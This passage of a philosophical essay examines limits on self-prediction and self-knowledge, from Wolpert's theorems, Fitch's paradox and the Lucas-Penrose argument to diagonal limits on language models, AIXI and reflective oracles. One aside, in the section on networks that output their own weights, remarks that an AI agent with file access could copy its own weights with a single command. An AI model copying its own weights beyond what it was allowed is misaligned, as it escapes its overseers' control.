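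By a third theorem, no two devices can *strongly infer* each other, even if they are not distinguishable. One device strongly infers another if, for each setup of the other device and each of the two questions about its answer, the first device has a setup that forces the other into that setup and guarantees that the first answers the question correctly.

These theorems don't depend on assumptions about the laws of physics or the speed of computers. Wolpert concludes that, "in a limited sense", Laplace was wrong. But the first theorem has little to do with the future. Wolpert points out that it still holds if the device answers after the event, or if someone has already programmed the correct value into it.

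The theorem also does not show that a device is ignorant of its own answer. Suppose the question is "Is your answer yes?" Either reply, yes or no, is correct and settles what the device's answer is. The device fails to infer itself only because Wolpert's definition also requires a correct reply to the opposite question, "Is your answer no?"

### Forecasts that come true

An agent that orders tea every morning can contain a predictor of its own orders that always outputs "tea" and is always right. Wolpert's theorems do not apply to this agent's order, because they require the predicted quantity to take at least two values. An agent whose behaviour varies can also predict itself if it does whatever it forecasts, since whichever forecast it makes will then be correct.

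In a review of *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024), Dzhafarov describes an omniscient demon that tries to predict whether it will move or stay put in an hour. The demon knows it can contravene any prediction it makes, and Dzhafarov thinks this leads to "predictive paralysis". But the forecast is false only if the demon actually contravenes it, so a demon that intends to keep to its forecast has no reason to be paralysed. The paper under review denies that puzzles of this kind show that determinism leaves room for free will.

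Economists have studied the same problem for public forecasts, which can change what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can still be correct if a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Herbert Simon published a similar proof the same year and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

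Suppose that a town is voting on a new swimming pool, and that p is the forecast share of residents who will turn out and vote for it. If the pool seems certain to win, some supporters stay at home, so the actual share is 0.7 − 0.4p. A forecaster who announces 0.7 will see a result of 0.42. Announcing 0.42 would have led to 0.532, and announcing 0.532 would have led to about 0.487. These results close in on the forecast that comes true:

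p = 0.7 − 0.4p

1.4p = 0.7

p = 0.5

For shares between 0 and 1, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. There may be several. For example, if a forecast that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money, "it will fail" and "it will survive" may each be correct if announced.

Votes come in whole numbers, so the reaction cannot be continuous. In a village of nine residents with the same reaction, a forecast of k votes leads to 6.3 − 0.4k votes, rounded to the nearest whole number. A forecast of 4 gives 4.7, which rounds to 5, and a forecast of 5 gives 4.3, which rounds to 4. No forecast is exactly right, but the forecasts of 4 and 5 miss by only one vote, which would hardly matter in a large town.

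Economies can present a more serious difficulty. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

Even a contrary agent can be forecast correctly if it randomises. If it orders tea with probability 1 − p when the forecast probability of tea is p, a forecast of 1/2 is correct. Given that forecast every morning, the agent will order tea on about fifty mornings out of a hundred, but the café cannot tell from the forecast which drink to prepare on any particular morning.

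### Unpredictable actions and unobservable subjects

MacKay's work suggests one reason to think that, if some agents cannot predict their own actions, we have found the missing subject. He imagined a "cerebroscope" that would let people watch their own brains. According to Tinker, it could show everything except the area processing the picture at that moment, just as a video camera pointed at its own monitor eventually fails to produce a picture. This area resembles the part of the brain that, in MacKay's view, no forecast can correctly describe to its owner. So the same part of a person might be both unobservable and unpredictable to that person.

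The comparison with the camera is weak. A camera pointed at its own monitor shows pictures within pictures, much like Royce's map, and loses detail only because the screen has limited resolution. A recording would also let the person see later what the processing area had been doing.

A better case starts from the experience of deciding. In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink contrasts a person's own description of her thoughts and feelings with an outside description of her brain states. When choosing between tea and coffee, she does not normally try to forecast her choice from evidence. Ismael compares a decision to a self-fulfilling prediction. Whatever the person decides, it will be true that she decided it, so she can settle the question without first finding out the answer. One might conclude that the subject is the one who decides. Her decision does not exist until she makes it,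 which would explain both why she cannot predict it and why she cannot find herself among the things she has evidence about.

However, an agent can be unpredictable without being unobservable, and vice versa. The contrary program can print its own text and display the forecast it has just received, and anyone can inspect the wiring of Ismael's box, yet both falsify the forecasts they receive. A woman who orders tea every morning can predict her next order, but if Schopenhauer was right that the subject is never known, predicting her order correctly does not reveal it to her.

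A defender could say that the program and the box do not really decide anything, and that the woman is not deciding while she predicts. But people often know what they will do *because* they have decided. Elizabeth Anscombe contrasted "I'm going to be sick" with "I'm going to go for a walk". The second normally expresses an intention, and someone who says it usually knows what she is about to do without inferring it from evidence about herself. Deciding therefore often gives a person the knowledge of her next action that, according to the self-prediction claim, must be incomplete.

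Even the contrary agent can work out what it will order. Once it has the forecast "tea", it needs only its own rule to conclude that it will order coffee. This conclusion will be right as long as the agent does not treat it as another forecast to defy.

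## Truths that only one subject cannot know

MacKay's scientist could write a true description of a man's brain that the man would be wrong to believe. Truths about what people know can behave in the same way, and for some of them there is a short proof. Suppose that Ann is working in a windowless basement. It has started to rain, and Bob can see the rain from his desk upstairs. This sentence is then true:

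*It is raining, and Ann does not know that it is raining.*

Bob can know this, but Ann cannot. The proof assumes only that whatever someone knows is true, and that anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them.

1. Suppose that Ann knows the whole sentence.
2. Then she knows its first part, that it is raining.
3. She also knows its second part, that Ann does not know that it is raining.
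4. Whatever she knows is true, so by line 3 she does not know that it is raining.
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so Ann does not know the whole sentence.

If Bob is the one who knows the sentence, the same steps show that Bob knows it is raining and Ann does not. These facts are about different people, so they do not conflict.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen used the word "blindspot" for a proposition that is consistent but that a given person cannot know at a given time. Dodd (2015), in *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots*, finds this proof in a 1984 article by Sorensen. Sorensen (1988), in *Blindspots*, applied the idea to a large family of puzzles. He challenged the assumptions that whatever one person can know, anyone else can know too, and that whatever a person can know at one time, she can know at any other. For example, if Ann comes upstairs at one o'clock, she can learn that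 it was raining at noon and that she did not know it then, but she could not have known this at noon.

If Bob phones Ann in the basement and says "It's raining and you don't know it", he is right when he starts speaking. If Ann believes him, she learns that it is raining, and the sentence is no longer true. So learning about the weather removes this blindspot, although she can never know what Bob said while it is still true. If she knew every truth, there would be no truths of the form "p, and Ann does not know that p" for her to miss.

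### Relative to Ann, but not to her point of view

The proof does not depend on how Ann thinks of herself, so it needs no first-person content. Suppose she has lost her memory, like Lingens in the library. She sees rain through a window and reads in a note that Ann does not know it is raining. She may well believe both that it is raining and that Ann does not know it, but she does not know both, because she is Ann and seeing the rain has made the note false.

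Whether the subject recognises herself does matter in a related puzzle about belief. In 1942 G. E. Moore discussed the strange remark "it is raining but I do not believe it". Someone could believe this without contradiction, because people can have false beliefs about what they believe. It is irrational only for someone who realises that the beliefs in question are her own. With her memory gone, Ann could reasonably, though wrongly, believe that it is raining and that Ann does not believe it.

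The limit on Ann's knowledge is therefore relative to her, but it follows from logic and is not a fact about perspective. Similarly, nobody can be taller than herself. This rules out Ann being taller than Ann, but Bob may still be taller than her. So a truth that one subject cannot know, and others can, need not depend on a point of view.

This limit need not have much to do with minds either. Suppose a swimming pool has a noticeboard on which every notice is true. The board cannot carry the notice "The pool is closed, and nothing on the pool's board states that the pool is closed", because posting it there would make its second half false. A board across the road can carry it. The reasoning is the same as in Ann's case, but nobody would conclude that the pool's board has a hidden subject.

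### Truths that nobody ever knows

The logician Frederic Fitch published a more general result in 1963, which applies to everybody and not just to Ann. Suppose that the number of leaves on a certain oak on a certain day in 1850 was even, and that nobody ever counted them. Then it is true that the number was even and that nobody ever knows it was. Anyone who knew this whole truth would know that the number was even, which would make the second part false. So nobody could know the whole truth.

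It follows that if there are any truths that nobody ever knows, there are truths that nobody *can* know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) reports that Fitch got the proof in 1945 from an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Alonzo Church. The proof is awkward for philosophers who hold that truth is whatever people could in principle verify, because it shows that if every truth is knowable, every truth is known by someone at some time. Timothy Williamson calls it an "embarrassment" for them, not a paradox.

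Some of these philosophers have answered by changing the logic. Intuitionistic logic does not allow every double negation to cancel out, so "there are no unknown truths" does not imply "every truth is known to someone". But it still implies that if nobody ever knows that the number of leaves was even, it was not even, and that if nobody ever knows that it was not even, then it is not the case that it was not even. If nobody ever finds out either way, these two conclusions contradict each other. An intuitionist who thinks that every truth is knowable therefore cannot accept that nobody ever finds out, though that seems to be what happened.

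Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 that someone in another possible situation could play Bob's role. This person counts leaves and studies what might have happened instead, and she might know that in *our* situation the number is even and nobody ever knows it. Williamson objects that it is unclear how she could think about our situation in particular. If she used the word "actual", she would be referring to her own situation, and nothing here has any causal connection with her. I think this objection is serious, because Bob's knowledge of Ann's blindspot depends not just on his being someone else, but also on his working in the same building and being able to tell which person he is thinking about.

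### The paradox of the knower

Teachers can create blindspots too. If a teacher tells a class "You will have a test tomorrow, and you do not know that you will", this may be true, and the teacher in the next room can know it, but the class cannot. In the full surprise examination puzzle, the test can fall on any day of the following week. The pupils argue that it cannot be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would be expecting it. They then rule out Thursday in the same way, and so on until no day is left. In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague reduced this to what Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes as a purified form, the paradox of the knower. A simple version uses this sentence, which we can call k:

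*Ann does not know that this sentence is true.*

1. If Ann knows k, then k is true.
2. If k is true, Ann does not know k, because that is what k means.
3. So Ann does not know k.
4. That is exactly what k states, so k is true.

So far, k is simply another blindspot. Bob can follow the four lines and know that k is true. Unlike the sentence about the rain, k does not stop being true when Ann learns more about the world. The difficulty is that Ann can follow the argument as well:

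5. Ann knows that lines 1 and 2 are correct.
6. Ann knows whatever she correctly deduces from things she knows.
7. Ann deduces k from lines 1 and 2, so she knows k, which contradicts line 3.

This argument leads to a contradiction and needs more assumptions than the rain proof, which used two principles to reach an ordinary conclusion. It requires a sentence like k, and it assumes that what is known is true, that Ann knows this, and that she can extend her knowledge by deduction. Arithmetic can supply the sentence through the substitution that Gödel used. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes Kaplan and Montague's result as a generalization of Tarski's theorem.

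One option is to reject line 6, at least for k. Ann's belief in k would then be true and supported by a valid proof from premises she knows, but it would not count as knowledge. Bob would know k from the same proof, and the only relevant difference between them would be that k is about Ann.

Another is to divide knowledge into levels. Level-one knowledge covers sentences that do not mention knowledge, level-two knowledge covers sentences about level-one knowledge, and so on. If k means that Ann has no level-one knowledge of k, then k is true, and she can have level-two knowledge of it without contradiction. But then no single kind of knowledge includes everything Ann knows. Levels also do not clearly remove the blindspot about the rain. If Ann has level-two knowledge that it is raining and that she lacks level-one knowledge of this, then she knows a fact about the weather, which ought to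 count as level-one knowledge too.

In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, Grim argues that the usual lesson drawn from the paradox is not enough on its own to escape it. The lesson is that "Ann knows that" should attach to a sentence to make a longer one, as "not" does, instead of describing sentences by their names or code numbers. Gödel's substitution, which relies on code numbers, could then no longer produce k. The proof about the rain works either way, because it never uses a sentence that refers to itself.

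JC Beall prefers to accept the contradiction and thinks some truths are both known and unknown. This also gives Beall an answer to Fitch, since someone who knew the truth about the leaves would just be in another such contradictory state.

Grim uses the knower paradox to argue against omniscience. A being that knew every truth would know whether it is raining, but it would face its own version of k. Whether this refutes omniscience depends on how we resolve the paradox. If k does not express a truth, an omniscient being can fail to know it and still know every truth.

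### Whiteley's sentence about Lucas

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that limits of this kind apply to machines but not to minds. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system. If the system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that is true but that the machine cannot prove. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that, for any machine proposed as a model of the mind, the mind can do something that the machine cannot.

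C. H. Whiteley replied in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) that this looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the sentence for which Whiteley's reply became known:

*Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula.*

The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, because Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Anyone else can assert it without contradiction, and so could a machine that reasoned about Lucas from outside. Having a truth that one cannot consistently assert is therefore not a special weakness of machines.

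In *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), Lucas answers that he never claimed to be superior to machines, only different from each one. This is a fair reply, because two things can both have limits and still be different. But to show that he differs from a given machine, Lucas must establish its Gödel sentence, which requires knowing that the machine is consistent. The machine can also prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. But by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove that it is consistent, and if Lucas is that machine, he cannot prove it either.

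One of Lucas's answers is that an inconsistent system can prove anything, while people are selective about what they accept and correct contradictions when they notice them. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), a lecture from 1990, he also compares the contest to a two-stage examination. Whoever proposes a machine as a model of Lucas's mind must first vouch for its consistency. If they will not, the machine fails at once. If they do, Lucas can infer that its Gödel sentence is true, which the machine cannot do, so it fails the second stage.

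The second stage is an unfair test because somebody else tells Lucas that the machine is consistent. If the machine received the same information as a new premise, it could prove the sentence too. Lucas would object that adding a premise makes it a different machine, but by the same reasoning, learning the premise makes him different from the Lucas the machine was supposed to model.

*Satan stultified* (2003), a reprint of a 1968 article, gives a further argument. Lucas grants that the philosopher Hilary Putnam could say of him, "The system is consistent, but Lucas cannot see that its Gödel sentence is true." Lucas cannot say this about himself, because once he grants that the system is consistent, he can see that the sentence is true. Putnam would have the same problem if the system were supposed to represent him. Since neither can accept such a claim about himself, Lucas concludes, "So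 mechanism must be false."

The blindspot about the rain shows what is wrong with this inference. Ann cannot consistently accept that it is raining and that she does not know it, yet both may be true. There are truths of this kind about everyone, and they are no less true because the person they concern cannot consistently accept them. Lucas ends by calling the belief in his own consistency "an act of faith". That may be reasonable, but a machine, like Lucas, could be consistent without having a proof of it.

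Lucas also argued that minds should do better because a machine can take its own performance into account only by acquiring a new part, which makes it a different machine, whereas a conscious being can consider itself and remain the same being. This almost reverses the elusiveness claim, since it makes self-knowledge the distinctive strength of minds. But by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain and use its own text without any new part, so needing a new part cannot be what separates machines from minds.

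### Penrose's belief in his own soundness

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough, 1995) summarises the later version. Suppose a formal system F captures everything Penrose finds "unassailably true" in mathematics, and he knows this. Penrose thinks it would be unreasonable to doubt the basis of his unassailable beliefs, so he must believe that F is sound, meaning everything it proves is true. He then concludes that F's Gödel sentence is true. F cannot prove that sentence, so F did not capture all his unassailable beliefs.

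Penrose replies to the worry about consistency that mathematicians cannot seriously doubt their own soundness. McCullough answers with a variant of Whiteley's sentence: "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose's unassailable beliefs are all true, this sentence is true and is not one of them. Penrose can follow that reasoning, so if he also unassailably believes that he is sound, he will come to believe the sentence unassailably, which makes it false. This argument does not require Penrose to be a computer. McCullough also points out that Gödel's theorem covers some systems that no computer could run, such as standard set theory with every truth of arithmetic added as an axiom, so being non-computable would not exempt Penrose from the limit.

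A defender of Penrose could restrict the claim to arithmetic, which contains no sentences about Roger Penrose. McCullough anticipates this defense and argues that the problem will return if science ever produces a mathematical theory of the brain, because "Penrose finds this unassailable" could then be translated into a formula. McCullough therefore thinks Penrose's argument, if it worked, would rule out every mathematical description of the mind, and Penrose does not want to put the mind beyond science.

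What survives is a limit on self-knowledge, and it has the same form as Ann's ignorance of the rain. Suppose that some program M outputs exactly the statements of arithmetic that Ann can establish, and that all the statements she can establish are true. Ann might know either of these facts, but she cannot know both:

1. If she knew both, she would know that everything M outputs is true.
2. She could then work out that M's Gödel sentence is true and that M does not output it.
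3. But M outputs every statement of arithmetic that Ann can establish, so it does output the sentence.

One might object that Ann's conclusion would rely partly on a brain scan that identified M as her program, so it would not be pure arithmetic and M need not output it. Penrose deals with this by considering a new system that includes whatever follows from the information in the scan.

Gaifman (2000), in *What Godel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, similarly concludes that if a computer simulates all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully grasp how it works. Ann could still have a complete printout of M, follow every step and know that M is her own program, but she could not know that it never makes a mistake. So even with this blindspot, Ann can describe herself, but she cannot certify the reasoning she describes. Bob may be able to do that for her if he has stronger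 principles to work from.

### What a blindspot hides

Dodd describes a blindspot that concerns a person's feelings. Suppose Bob knows that it is raining and also hopes that it is. People hope only for things they are not certain of, so Bob must be less than certain of something he knows. If people who know that they know something are always certain of it, Bob cannot know that he both knows and hopes that it is raining. To know this, he would have to know that he knows it is raining, so he would be certain of it and could not hope for it.

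Dodd is sympathetic to that premise but relies on a weaker one, that someone who knows that she knows has *some* chance of being certain. This seems too weak. There is some chance that a die landed on four given that it landed on an even number, and no chance given that it landed below four, but a die that lands on two meets both descriptions. With the stronger premise the argument works, and there are truths about Bob's state of mind that a perceptive friend can know and Bob cannot. The truth he misses is about one hope, though, and he may know much else about what he hopes for.

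Blindspots cannot be what Schopenhauer meant, because he thought nobody ever knows the subject, whereas Bob easily knows Ann's blindspots. They fit the modest version of the present-act claim better, since it also allows a person to learn later what she missed, as Ann learns at one o'clock what she was missing at noon.

The rain proof applies to thoughts too. For any thought, Ann cannot know that the sentence "Ann is having this thought and does not know that she is having it" is true. If the present-act claim is correct, some sentence of this kind is true whenever Ann is thinking. But the proof does not show that any of them are ever true. If Ann knows of each thought as she has it, as Brentano's theory suggests, the sentence about that thought is false, just as the sentence about the rain is false when Ann knows it is raining.

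## Whether the argument binds every possible AI system

The proof about Ann and the rain does not depend on Ann being human. If Ann were a chatbot, Ann still could not know that "it is raining and Ann does not know that it is raining." So at least one limit on knowledge applies to every possible AI system, though it is as much about the weather as about Ann. To prove that an AI system must be missing from its own knowledge, we would need premises that hold for systems of any size and design, and a conclusion about the system as the one that knows.

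Diagonal arguments might prove that no possible AI system can observe itself, because they apply to anything whose states give yes-or-no answers about those same states. But some AI systems do not fit that description, such as those that choose their answers partly at random and those that may never answer.

### Instructions that no model can follow

A language model is a neural network that reads a text, called its context, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Suppose a model always picks the most likely one, so that chance plays no part, and answers only yes or no. Its context contains instructions followed by a text to judge. If the instructions are "Is this text in French?", a good model answers yes about a French recipe and no about an English one.

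Instructions are texts too, so the model can apply them to themselves. For example, "Is this text in French?" gets the answer no about itself, because it is in English. Suppose some instructions B got the answer yes about exactly those instructions that get the answer no about themselves. If B got a yes about itself, it should have got a no, and if it got a no, it should have got a yes. So no such instructions exist.

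The diagonal argument applies fully here, because the model gives a definite answer about every text that fits in its context, and we can pair any instructions with a copy of themselves. A larger model would have the same limit, since it would lack its own version of B. But nothing about the model is hidden. A short program could run the model on each set of instructions paired with itself and reverse the answer. The model may also correctly report its own size, who trained it, and what it answers when it applies the question "Is this text in French?" to that same question.

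### Limits of size

Many practical limits on a model's self-knowledge have a simpler source, which is limited capacity. Suppose a model has eight billion 16-bit weights, or 128 billion bits in total, and its context holds a million tokens (the words and word fragments it reads). With a vocabulary of 131,072, or 2¹⁷, tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, and the whole context at most 17 million. The weights would fill about 7,500 contexts, so the model cannot hold arbitrary weights verbatim in its context.

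The word "arbitrary" is needed because some sets of weights have short descriptions. If every weight were 0, one sentence would describe them all. A recipe containing the training program, its random seed and the names of the data files might also fit in the context. If training is exactly repeatable, this recipe determines every weight, though only someone with the data and a great deal of computing power could work them out.

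A context of about 7.5 billion tokens would remove the limit. Even with the smaller context, the model could read its weights from a file a piece at a time, as people consult encyclopedias they could never memorise. The limit also applies equally to any other model's weights, since a context too small for eight billion numbers can't hold them regardless of which model they belong to.

Time imposes a similar limit. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) points out that no machine with a fixed time limit can simulate its own full run within that limit, because simulating a step takes longer than performing it. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, a machine with a limit of 1,000 steps can simulate only 100 steps of its own run. A machine with a limit of 10,000 could simulate the first machine's entire run, but only 1,000 steps of its own. The paper regards this as an instance of Lawvere's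 theorem. However, the result limits only step-by-step simulation, since an agent that always orders tea can predict its order without simulating anything.

### Networks that output their own weights

A computer program can print its own text by using one stored text twice. A neural network has a harder time outputting its own weights, because it usually has far more weights than outputs. If the last layer has 100 inputs and 10 outputs, that layer alone has 1,000 weights.

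Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, solved this problem by having a network output one weight at a time. Given a position, such as "weight number 5,000", the network should output the value of that weight. They trained it to reduce the sum of the squared errors, which is awkward because every adjustment to the weights also changes the correct outputs.

Their network had 20,100 trainable weights. Its total error was 90.16 before training, and the most successful standard method reduced it to 32.10. The average error per weight fell from 0.067 to 0.040, so the network's copy of its own weights was still rough. They got their best result by alternating ordinary training with "regeneration", which replaces the weights with the network's own outputs. When they also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, it became worse at copying itself as it got better at recognising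 digits.

A network whose weights are all 0 is also a solution, though a trivial one, because it outputs 0 for every position and so describes all its weights correctly. Complete self-description therefore need not involve anything we would call self-knowledge.

*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that no network can output all its weights at once, since each additional output needs at least one more weight, and doubts that networks using an indirect method truly replicate themselves. It instead proposes networks that contain all the information needed to build a copy of the mechanism that produced them. This standard for replication seems too strict, because a program that prints its text one character at a time still prints all of it. A more serious gap in Chang and Lipson's network is that it never outputs the fixed table of random numbers that feeds each position into it.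 With 20,100 positions and 100 units, the table contains about two million numbers. But a short program could regenerate the table from a seed, so the gap comes from the design and not from logic.

An AI agent with access to the file that stores its weights has the easier option of copying the file with one command. It doesn't need to be able to state any of the numbers in the file, just as von Neumann's machine duplicates its tape without interpreting it.

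### Random answers and missing answers

Most language models choose at random among the likelier continuations, so the same instructions may get a yes one time and a no another. Suppose we want instructions B that reverse these probabilities. If "Is this text in French?" gets a yes about itself 10% of the time, B should get a yes about that question 90% of the time. When the model applies B to B's own text, the probability p of a yes must equal 1 − p. Setting p to 0.5 satisfies this without contradiction, so such instructions may exist.

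Randomness does not help with every question. Suppose B must always answer yes about instructions that have at most a 0.5 probability of answering yes about themselves, and always answer no about all others. The contradiction then returns, because no probability fits B's answer about itself. Software usually produces random numbers by applying a formula to a seed, and if we treat the seed as part of the instructions, every answer is definite again.

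Other systems may not answer at all. Suppose a model can run copies of itself, and its instructions are "Run a copy of yourself that applies this text to itself, then give the opposite answer". If it applies these instructions to themselves, it runs forever, like the earlier program that reverses its own output. *The gate of self-address* (2026) notes that Lawvere's theorem can accommodate programs like this. The lack of an answer counts as one more value, and since reversal leaves that value unchanged, reversal has a fixed point.

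Engineers usually set a time limit, after which the system reports a failure. Unlike endless silence, a reported failure is something another program can detect and respond to. So no set of instructions for such a system returns a yes for exactly those sets of instructions that return a no or a failure when applied to themselves.

One version of the limit holds for every possible AI system, because it allows for random answers, silence and unlimited computing power. Instructions "cover" a text if they make a given system reliably answer yes about it. No set of instructions covers all and only the texts that do not cover themselves when used as instructions. This is Thomson's theorem with "covers" in place of "sees". But as with the three people looking into hand mirrors, the limit could hold even if every set of instructions covered itself.

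### A predictor outside the class it predicts

Unlimited computing power would remove the limits that come from a system's finite size, but not those that come from the diagonal argument. Ord and Kieu's *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* points out that a contradiction arises only if machines of some type can compute the diagonal function for their own type. A hypothetical machine more powerful than any computer could therefore determine which ordinary programs stop, but it could not do this for every machine of its own type.

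A similar argument about prediction leads to a theory of intelligence that does leave out its own agent. Suppose a predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and forecasts the next digit. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence that makes every forecast wrong by repeatedly running the predictor on the digits so far and adding the opposite of its forecast.

For example, the majority predictor forecasts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It starts with 0, so the sequence that contradicts it starts with 1. It then forecasts 1, so the next digit is 0. The digits are now tied, so it forecasts 0 and the next digit is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0, and the majority predictor is always wrong. A predictor that starts with 0 and then always forecasts a change would be wrong only about the first digit of this sequence. The sequence that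 contradicts this second predictor is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the majority predictor forecasts every digit after the first correctly.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives the general result that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, although for every computable sequence some predictor succeeds. The proof that a universal predictor cannot be computable is short:

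1. Suppose that a predictor eventually forecasts every computable sequence correctly.
2. If the predictor were computable, the sequence that contradicts it would be computable too.
3. The predictor would get every digit of that sequence wrong, which contradicts line 1.
4. So the predictor is not computable.

Hilary Putnam used a diagonal proof of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which Putnam saw as an attempt to specify a universal learning machine. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction combines the forecasts of all possible programs, giving shorter programs more weight. It does succeed on every computable sequence, but only by making the sacrifice that line 4 requires. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it eventually converges to correct predictions on all computable patterns, and explains that a mixture like Solomonoff's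 is not hard to define in theory.

For example, suppose a mixture gives weight 1/2 to the program "all 1s" and 1/4 each to "1, 0, 1, 0 and so on" and "all 0s". The first digit then has a probability of 3/4 of being 1. The contrary sequence always takes the less likely digit, so it starts with 0. Only "all 0s" fits that start, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1 for the next digit, and the contrary sequence continues with 1. None of the three programs produces 0, 1, so the contrary sequence lies outside the mixture's class, even though it is easy to compute.

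### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that combines this kind of prediction with planning. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that might be producing the observations and rewards, and a program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ. AIXI discards any program that does not fit what has happened so far and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

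Suppose two programs remain. In the first, which is 3 bits long, pressing the left button earns 1 point and pressing the right button earns nothing. In the second, which is 5 bits long, pressing the right button earns 3 points and pressing the left button earns nothing. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 points for pressing left and 0.6 for pressing right, so AIXI presses left.

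All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable, but AIXI itself is not, so none of them can exactly describe a world that contains AIXI.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei can hold every possible version of the game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. They contrast him with Emmy, who, like every real agent, is part of the world she acts on.

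Emmy faces both a limit of size and a problem of self-reference. A fully detailed model of her world would have to include her, so it would need to be as big as she is. Even with enough room, the problem of self-reference would remain. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road while the builders read the map and build the road somewhere else. The limit of size does not make all accurate self-knowledge impossible. They allow that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only roughly.

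AIXI can still make good forecasts in a world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a mixture never does much worse than any predictor it includes. If a computable rule has an initial weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss over all its predictions is at most 10 bits more than the rule's, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. So if some computable rule predicts AIXI's world fairly well, AIXI will do almost as well. They add that nobody has a comparable guarantee about how good its actions will be.

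AIXI is also missing from its own hypotheses by design, because those hypotheses are programs that take its actions as inputs and do not predict them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, change only this feature. Their "joint AIXI" uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its own actions along with everything else, but the mixture still does not include the process that chooses the actions.

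Wyeth and Hutter test the prediction method on a very simple environment, which returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the mixture never fully learns this rule and keeps assigning the correct reward a probability well below 1. This happens partly because some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next digit add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by their sum corrects this, so that 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction the mixture learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They leave open whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences that cause the failure.

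### Reflective oracles

Another approach is to extend the hypotheses until they include the agent. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. If both could predict each other perfectly, whoever was about to lose would switch. If both players are programs and each tries to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. A device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would not help, because the players would now be programs that use the device, and it could not solve the halting problem for those.

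Their solution is a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that makes a true FairBot possible. It answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than a number p, even if that program uses the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Consider a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.3. It outputs 1 if the answer is no, and 0 if the answer is yes. If q is the probability that the oracle answers yes, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q:

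1. If 1 − q were greater than 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes, so q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0.
2. If 1 − q were less than 0.3, the oracle would have to answer no, so q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1.
3. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q is 0.3, and the oracle answers yes 70% of the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, using a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. This theorem extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that sometimes permit a range of outputs. For example, the discontinuous rule "output 1 if v is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise" gains a fixed point at 0.5 if we permit any output from 0 to 1 when v is 0.5. They also show that agents using the oracle to choose their best action always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half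 the time.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used reflective oracles to solve an older problem about learning. An agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some probability to the way the other agents actually behave. The problem is to find a large collection of strategies that also contains the best strategy for an agent who is uncertain which of them the others are using. Small collections are easy to find. In a repeated game where players can cooperate or defect, one such collection contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. But if "cooperate, then copy the other player's last move" is added, the best strategy may lie outside the collection.

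Leike and colleagues let the hypotheses be all programs that can use a reflective oracle. The mixture of these hypotheses is also such a program, and so is the best strategy for an agent that believes the mixture. The agent's hypotheses therefore include the agent itself. Leike and colleagues also prove that an ordinary computer can approximate one of these oracles with a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can generally tell when they have settled. The oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could work out the oracle's answer about itself without querying it, and then reliably do the opposite.

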